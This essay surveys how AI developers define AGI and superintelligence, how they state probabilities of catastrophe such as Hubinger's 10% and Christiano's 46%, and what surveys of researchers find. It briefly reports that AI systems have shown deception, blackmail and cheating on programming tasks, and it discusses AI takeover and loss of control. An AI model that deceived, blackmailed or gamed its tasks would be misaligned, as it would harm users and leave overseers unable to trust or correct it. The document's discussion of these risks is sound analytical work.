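# How AI developers and engineers discuss AGI safety and societal risk

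## Who builds advanced AI and what they mean by AGI, safety and risk

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these frontier developers, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company compete with them. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data to write, reason and operate a computer. Several openly intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some also aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" (quoted in a compilation by the campaign group ControlAI).

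Many of the people building advanced AI say publicly that it could end very badly, even in human extinction. Others in the industry find the idea silly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and that it was "no different than how microwaves work"; the journalist Garrison Lovely includes the exchange in his collection of executives' statements. To understand either kind of remark, a reader needs to know what sort of person is speaking and what that person means by ambiguous terms such as "AGI", "safety" and "risk".

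### Kinds of speaker

Chief executives do most of the public talking. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind see models months before outsiders do, and they know what their companies plan to spend. Amodei draws on this access in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) when he mentions "how even the next few months of models are shaping up". Outsiders cannot check such a claim when it is made, and it covers only the next few months, not the next ten years. A chief executive also speaks for a company, with investors to reassure and regulators to persuade. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology "can come off like propagandists", and because he thinks spending too much time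 "talking your book" (promoting what one has a stake in) is bad for the soul.

Capabilities researchers work on making models able to do more, including through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They know which methods work and which experiments failed, much of which their employers never publish, though in a large company each researcher may know about only a small part of the work. In public they usually speak for themselves, within what their employer allows. They can be franker than their bosses about how little anyone understands. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was then a researcher there, said in May 2024 that "our understanding is rudimentary in a lot of ways still", and that if AGI came much sooner than expected the company might want to slow training and deployment a little.

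Safety researchers work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Some work for the frontier developers and have access to unreleased models. Others work at universities and non-profit organisations, where they have less access but don't have to criticise their own employer's products. They know in detail how models misbehave under test. This knowledge is valuable, but it comes from a selected sample because their job is to look for failures. Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it "a false dichotomy" to discuss the two separately, saying that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. This position is convenient for a company that wants to build more capable models, but it is partly right, because researchers cannot study how a model deceives its users until they have a model able to do it.

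Product engineers turn models into tools customers can use. They see failures in practice that benchmarks often miss, but they may know no more than a well-read outsider about the next model or about theories of how AI could escape control. Academics also lack inside knowledge of the next model. They are freer to say that a company is wrong, although many have worked for one. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner at New York University, spent years as a leading AI researcher at Meta.

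Experts in building AI models are not always experts in the arguments about AI's dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how well they knew various technical terms. All had some familiarity with machine learning algorithms, but 63% (70% among academics) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Safety researchers knew the safety terms better than other respondents did, but knew some of the harder machine learning terms slightly less well. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

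### Alignment, self-improvement and the size of the harm

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a problem because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They train the model and then find out how it behaves, which Amodei compares to growing something instead of building it. He lists deception, blackmail and cheating on programming tasks among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown. Alignment concerns what a system tends to do, not what it is able to do. It is narrower than safety, because a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends but is still dangerous.

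Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training better AI systems with little human input. AI speeds up AI research, which yields systems that are more capable or cheaper to run in large numbers, and those systems speed up research further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains why this growth could be hyperbolic rather than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so a quantity might double every twelve months indefinitely. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity. The first doubling might take twelve months, the next six and the next three. Because these intervals add up to twenty-four months, the quantity would in theory become infinite within two years. Real systems do not reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions such as diminishing returns to research to bend the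 curve into an S shape well before then, but no one knows when. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the loop had already started, and that a generation of AI able to build the next one autonomously might be only a year or two away.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Societal risk covers large harms short of that, such as mass unemployment, misuse by criminals or states, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Amodei makes a similar distinction in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He thinks governments should for now treat frontier models as they treat aeroplanes, which can kill many people if badly made. He thinks the better comparison may eventually be weaponizable nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

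Speakers do not always keep to this line. The May 2023 statement signed by many AI leaders ranks extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which makes it one societal risk among several. Lovely records that in the same month Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, called AI an existential risk and then defined that as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which could also describe a disaster that billions survive.

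### Four ways to draw the line at AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper about military technology, to describe systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Companies took it up in the 2010s. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, written by critics of the industry, argues that companies first used the term as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people, and that it became central to their marketing.

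In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems able to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI evaluation organisation METR dates the charter to 2018 in an overview of definitions. Under this definition, a system must work largely without supervision and do better than people, rather than just match them, at most of the work that people pay for. Limiting the comparison to paid work gives the definition a real-world measure but leaves out abilities with no clear price.

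For a time, the definition of AGI had large financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, described a further condition that the systems be able to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, but setting a target was a reasonable way for the companies to avoid arguing about how to measure it.

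Google DeepMind's researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out "Levels of AGI" that compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile.
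- "Exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th.
- "Superhuman" performance, better than every human being, is superintelligence.

Morris and colleagues assign a system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be excellent at some and poor at a few. They exclude physical tasks but treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites. Because they rate potential, a system could qualify even if its developer keeps it in a laboratory. They rate autonomy on a separate scale because a developer can choose to limit how independently a very capable system acts. They place OpenAI's definition closest to "Exceptional AGI", two levels above the "Competent AGI" that they think fits most other definitions. They expect job displacement to become a serious concern around the "Expert" level, and many of the existential concerns to arise at the top two levels.

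Definitions of superintelligence differ even within one company. Morris and colleagues require only that a system outperform every individual human. In a later paper, Genewein and colleagues keep the "Competent" level as their definition of AGI, but reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster.

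Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He described it in *Machines of Loving Grace* and gave essentially the same description in 2026. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use all the tools a remote worker can, from a keyboard to video calls, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a good employee would. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single model of equal ability that was very expensive to run would not meet this description, which also requires speed and large numbers of copies.

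LeCun rejects the concept altogether. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in December 2025, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that evolution fitted people to a narrow band of tasks, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive what lies outside that band. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who seems superb at chess because other humans are so bad at it, though an ordinary computer program beats him easily. The paper concludes that a definition of AGI based on human ability does not describe generality, and that a definition covering literally every computable task describes something no finite machine could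 achieve.

Hassabis and Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They could both be right, since the first claim is about brains in principle and the second is about brains as they are. Legg, with Genewein and colleagues, treats truly universal AI as an unreachable theoretical limit, far above what he calls AGI. The sceptics have a stronger case against the term "human-level", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because there is no agreed set of tasks and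 no agreed way of adding up abilities.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can *learn* to outperform humans at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no skill. They would measure how quickly a system learns a new task rather than how many tasks it can already do.

### One imagined system, several verdicts

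Suppose a developer builds an AI that beats nearly every expert at programming and mathematics. At most other desk work, such as drafting a contract or planning a trip, it does slightly better than the typical person trained for the task. But it fails when put in sole charge of a small business for three months. It loses track of commitments, trusts a dishonest supplier and does not ask for help when it should.

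| Standard | Does the system meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | It is not highly autonomous, and its clear lead over people covers two kinds of work |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Probably | It passes the median on most cognitive tasks, but not knowing when to ask for help counts against it |
| "Exceptional AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | No | It reaches the 99th percentile in two fields only |
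| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Yes | Median human ability on most cognitive tasks is enough |
| Above the median in all ten mental faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Probably not | Its failures point to weak planning, social judgement or self-monitoring |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | No | It cannot work alone for weeks, and it is ordinary in most fields |
| "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Unknown | Everything depends on what it could learn, and how quickly |

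Three of the sources in the table come from Google DeepMind and have Legg as a co-author, but they judge this system differently. Morris and colleagues, like Genewein and colleagues, let strength on most tasks outweigh a few failures. Burnell and colleagues profile a system across ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, without setting a pass mark for AGI. They regard a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness that is likely to cause problems in real work. They also compare systems with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare them only with people who have the skill in question.

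The imagined system is close to existing ones. Genewein and colleagues write that AI has proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

The rows marked "no" offer little reassurance, because AI research consists mostly of programming and mathematics. A system that is good at both but could not keep a shop open might still help design its successor. It could then contribute more to recursive self-improvement than a broader but less intelligent system that qualified as AGI under every heading. Morris and colleagues make the related point that a model that masters chemical engineering before it acquires sound ethical reasoning may be dangerous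 at any level.

### How "near" and "far" can mean the same thing

Suppose two researchers both expect a system that qualifies as "Competent AGI" in 2027 and an AI that can run a business unaided in 2035. The one who uses the "Competent AGI" definition tells a reporter that AGI is about a year away. The other uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and says it is most of a decade away. The reporter mistakes this difference in definitions for a disagreement about what will happen.

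In December 2024 Altman said that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "will matter much less", and that many of the safety concerns people had raised would not arise at that moment. He expected a long period between what OpenAI calls AGI and what it calls superintelligence. If the threshold for AGI is set low enough, AGI can be close and fairly undramatic while the danger comes later. LeCun, by contrast, denies that there is any such thing as AGI, yet a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". A commenter there observed that most people would call that AGI.

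Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about how close advanced AI is. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, while Hassabis said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", whereas Amodei's definition requires a higher level of ability but only in most relevant fields. "Nowhere near" also describes how far current systems fall short, and fast progress could close a large gap in a few years. Hassabis's colleague Legg said in January 2025 that his old forecast, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, still seemed about right. But Hassabis and Amodei also disagree about how the technology works, which shared definitions would not resolve. Fortune reported Hassabis and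 LeCun as asserting that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, while Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar in form to today's language models.

### A short chronology

In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman opened the first of two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence by calling it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI published its charter in 2018. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, an AI safety transparency law that Anthropic had supported. *The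 Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January 2026, the same month as the exchanges at Davos. Later that year, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and banks, and developers issued a new joint statement. In June, Amodei called for binding rules that would let the US government block the release of a dangerous model.

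## What a developer's stated probability of catastrophe means

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. In a much-discussed X post in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed a colleague who had just resigned. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

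Hubinger's figure is more precise than most because he names an event and a deadline. To interpret any such figure, a reader needs to know what the speaker counts as doom, what period the figure covers, and how the speaker assumes people will respond. It also helps to know whether the percentage comes from counting past cases or from somebody's judgement.

The table compares Hubinger's estimate with those of five other people. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023. Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported. Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of the table's wording comes from ControlAI's compilation and from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a list on the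 If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next ten years |
| Hinton (2026) | 10–20% | AI takes over, or wipes out humanity (reports differ) | Often none |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
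| Musk (2025) | 10–20% | Robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years |
| Christiano (2023) | 20% | Most people die | Ten years after someone builds powerful AI |
| Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after someone builds powerful AI |
| Krakovna (2023) | About 20% | She herself dies from AI | Before 2100 |

### The event, the period and the conditions

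Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's 25% is for the broad category of things going really badly. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would surely fall into that category, but it would not count towards Hubinger's figure. The two Anthropic colleagues may therefore hold the same view. If 40% of Amodei's bad outcomes ended in extinction, his 25% would imply a 10% chance of extinction. They may also disagree a good deal, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

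Christiano's two figures show how much one person's answer can depend on the event being estimated. His 46% combines a 22% chance that AI systems take over, a further 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity ruins its prospects in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. His estimate that most people die is lower, at 20%, because he thought most people would survive in roughly half of all takeovers. Either figure could be listed as "Christiano's p(doom)", and a March 2023 list in SSC Podcast (2023) gave 10–20%.

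Lists of these estimates tend to lose the outcome and time frame that each person specified. Shendruk (2026), who criticizes the whole practice of giving such estimates in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. But Amodei gave that range in 2023 for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

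The two estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's ten years began when he posted, while Christiano's begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, which could happen in 2028, in 2060 or never. Christiano's 20% therefore assumes that such AI is built, whereas Hubinger had to account for the chance that it won't be built in time. To compare the two, a reader would first have to multiply Christiano's figure by the chance that such AI arrives within Hubinger's ten years.

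Conditions are the hardest part to recover, because speakers seldom state them. Christiano put the chance that the AI systems people build would take over at 15%, assuming people made the efforts he expected to prevent it. With no such effort, he thought the chance might be 50%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, similarly called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in June 2025, but said he was optimistic because humanity would unite against a danger it could see. Pichai could honestly give a high number or a low one, depending on whether he was asked to take that response into account.

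It is unclear whether Hubinger's 10% already allows for the safeguards he expects or describes what would happen without them. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports him as saying that current risks are low and that the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards, but the words quoted from his post contain no such condition. The figure is much more alarming if it already allows for the safeguards he expects.

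*If Anyone Builds It* objects to giving a single p(doom) because the same high figure can reflect two different views. One person may think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, while another may think the world could prevent it but won't. Only the first view gives reason to despair, and readers who mistake the second for the first may give up on preventing an avoidable catastrophe.

### Hinton's number and what sort of belief it expresses

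Reports differ on which event Hinton's 10–20% refers to. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him using it for the chance that AI systems "will take over". Another Fortune article describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years. If Christiano is right that most people would survive in about half of AI takeovers, treating a takeover figure as an extinction figure could roughly double the apparent risk of extinction.

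In June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His 10–20% figure is closer to a compromise between his own reasoning and the opinions of colleagues he respects. Adjusting in this way is sensible, since informed people who disagree can't all be right. But if each expert moves towards the others before speaking, their public figures will cluster, and the agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

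All of these are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief rather than measured frequencies. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling," and he presumably included himself. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in 2023 only that his figure was probably between 10% and 90%. Legg, asked in 2011 about the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Christiano warned that his answers shifted from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

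### Developers who think the probability is very low

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, says that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He gives no probability for either, so the risk his comparison implies depends on how likely one thinks a nuclear holocaust is. According to The Next Web, some other researchers put the chance of doom at effectively zero because they don't think the field is on course for the leap in ability that the warnings assume.

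Jensen Huang rejects such estimates. In September 2026, he called Hinton's range "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Surveys are needed to establish how common such low estimates are inside the companies, because anecdotes can mislead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who campaigns on AI risk, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" under 1%. LeCun was working at Meta at the time, so the remark may reflect whom Tallinn had met more than what people in the labs believed.

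### Working with the numbers

Suppose the chance of extinction over ten years is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so its chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The risk is therefore about 1.05% a year.

Krakovna's estimate is twice as large, at 20%, but she gave it in 2023 for the period up to 2100. Spread evenly over those 77 years, it comes to about 0.3% a year. If Hubinger's rate continued until 2100, the chance of extinction would be above 50%.

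However, a constant rate poorly describes what these people believe. If current risk is low and the danger begins with much more capable systems, most of the risk falls late in the decade. If the first five years carried no risk, each of the remaining five would need a risk of about 2.1% to reach the same total. Seeing no catastrophe in the first few years would then be weak evidence that Hubinger was wrong.

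Breaking an estimate into steps is also useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in the period, a 40% chance that people lose control of it if it arrives, and a 50% chance that extinction follows if they lose control. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 10%.

| Superintelligence arrives | People lose control | Extinction follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
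| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Even complete certainty that superintelligence is coming only doubles the total. The total can fall much further, since anyone who thinks one step is very unlikely will get a small number whatever they think of the others. Two researchers who differ only mildly at each step can also reach very different totals. In the row with 0.23, 0.19 and 0.23, each factor is roughly half as large, and the total is ten times lower.

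Multiplying best guesses can also mislead when the steps share a cause. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chances of losing control and of extinction following are both 0.1. If it is hard, they are 0.7 and 0.9. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the overall risk is half a percent in the easy case and about 32% in the hard one, which averages to 16% rather than the 10% obtained by multiplying the averages. The 16% combines two very different situations and doesn't describe the risk the researcher expects in either. Bates makes a related argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, far below the figures in the first table.

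### Do such numbers measure anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for any of these figures. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class, because past animal extinctions and the upheavals of the industrial revolution are almost no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.

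Theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would wreck world agriculture. They have no comparable equations for technological progress or government.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions would justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. A good record therefore can't show whether a person who says 1% should have said one in a million. The argument is somewhat weaker for probabilities as large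 as Hubinger's. By the same rough formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% could be identified after about ten thousand forecasts. Even then, it is doubtful that skill at predicting elections carries over to predictions about superintelligence.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public takes "10%" from an alignment scientist as an expert finding. He contrasts this with early debates about Covid, when epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study. He also objects that Hubinger graduated only in 2019. That seems beside the point, because if no field has a record of predicting such events, another twenty years in computing would not have given him one.

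Defenders of the practice reply that people have to make decisions anyway, and that every decision implies some estimate. A safeguard that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would remove one percentage point if the risk were 10%, but only a thousandth of a point if it were 0.01%. A government deciding how much to pay for the safeguard has to favour one end of that range, even if no official states a number.

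Avoiding numbers also leaves people guessing. Gold accepts that AI poses "serious risks" and wants researchers to warn about them in words, but "serious" could mean one in a thousand or one in three. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism. But this example also supports giving numbers, because without hers nobody would have known how much risk she considered optimistic.

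Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they allow that such forecasts may help companies. But they warn that once policymakers give a probability of catastrophe even a little weight, the stakes are so high that it could justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite.

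A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether the uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction has no reference class either. Their objection to developers' figures is sound as far as it goes, since the figures are not measurements and the second digit of "46%" means nothing. But the objection doesn't support a figure near zero, which would need its own evidence. A developer's number is best read as a report of how worried that person is, and it is more informative about that than an adjective.

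### The aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

Many people make sense of a 10% risk by imagining a journey. Hinton told the *Guardian* that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and admitting that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

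The comparison is right about the scale of the risk. An airliner that flew once a day, with a one-in-ten chance of crashing each time, would have about a 4% chance of lasting a month. No regulator would let it carry passengers, even at one in a hundred, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Hubinger's figure being accurate.

Shendruk objects that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a century of safety data, while the odds of extinction are based on none. The lack of data weakens the estimate more than it weakens the case for caution. If the person in charge of safety for a new aircraft with no flight record guessed that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, engineers would keep it on the ground until they knew more.

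The airplane comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do next. A nervous passenger can stay safe by not flying, but refusing to use AI protects nobody from a superintelligence, and a company that stops building it may only leave the work to rivals. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who never chose to take the risk, which makes the developers' position harder to defend than Boeing's.

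Cancelling a flight also gives up little, whereas some developers expect AI to cure diseases that now kill millions. A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably accept an operation with a one-in-ten chance of death, but that patient chooses only for themselves and usually has no safer operation to wait for. The systems Hubinger is worried about do not exist yet, so their builders can still redesign, delay or abandon them.

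Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. Developers can learn in the same way from small failures of AI systems, but not from an AI takeover, the failure Hubinger and Hinton fear most, because then "you don't get a second chance," as Hinton said.

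## What surveys and interviews of researchers have found

Well-known people's estimates reveal little about the views of the many thousands of AI researchers whom reporters never quote. Surveys and interviews reach more of them. The newest results suggest that researchers are cautious. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI research. Because a petition counts only the people who agree with it, it can't show what share of staff hold that view. A survey can estimate that share if the people who answer resemble those who don't and the wording doesn't bias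 their answers.

### Company staff and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried most often about concentrated power and about progress speeding up out of public view.

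Of the twenty who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do such research, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. Those who expected internal use mostly gave commercial reasons, saying that a released model would help rivals and that computing power used to serve customers can't also run experiments. Those who expected a release said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. Almost everyone favoured transparency measures, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a system crosses them.

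The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the frontier researchers were. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics as well as believers, but researchers who had never thought about the idea were unlikely to turn up in these searches, so the "20 of 25" figure applies to people who already took an interest in the subject.

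*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger survey, which gives a different impression. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and collected usable answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, most of them at universities or research organisations. It asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence.

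The question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of a flood of fake news might well name the fake news. The 3.4% also leaves out replies about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together the four categories make up about 10% of researchers, which is an upper limit because one reply could count under as many as three headings. Even with all four included, about nine in ten researchers put something else first.

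They were also optimistic. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. But optimism and worry often go together. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which Bao and colleagues classed 41% as "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

The two studies' findings about industry differ, but they can both be right because the studies covered different sets of companies. In the interviews, frontier staff took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. In the large survey, people in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). A "firm" in that survey could be any company that employs AI researchers, whereas Field and colleagues counted only five as frontier companies.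 People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. Once there, they see unreleased models, work with colleagues who share the expectation, and may own shares whose value depends on it. Neither study can separate these influences, and neither took a random sample of frontier staff.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

The most widely quoted figure for the whole profession is a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed the field repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, almost four times as many as in 2022.

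In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. A second question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version.

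A mean can be three times the median when a few people give very high answers. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 80%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 143, divided by nine, or about 16%. Without the most worried person's answer of 80%, the mean falls to about 8% and the median stays at 5%. No answer can be below zero, so a low answer can't offset the 80%.

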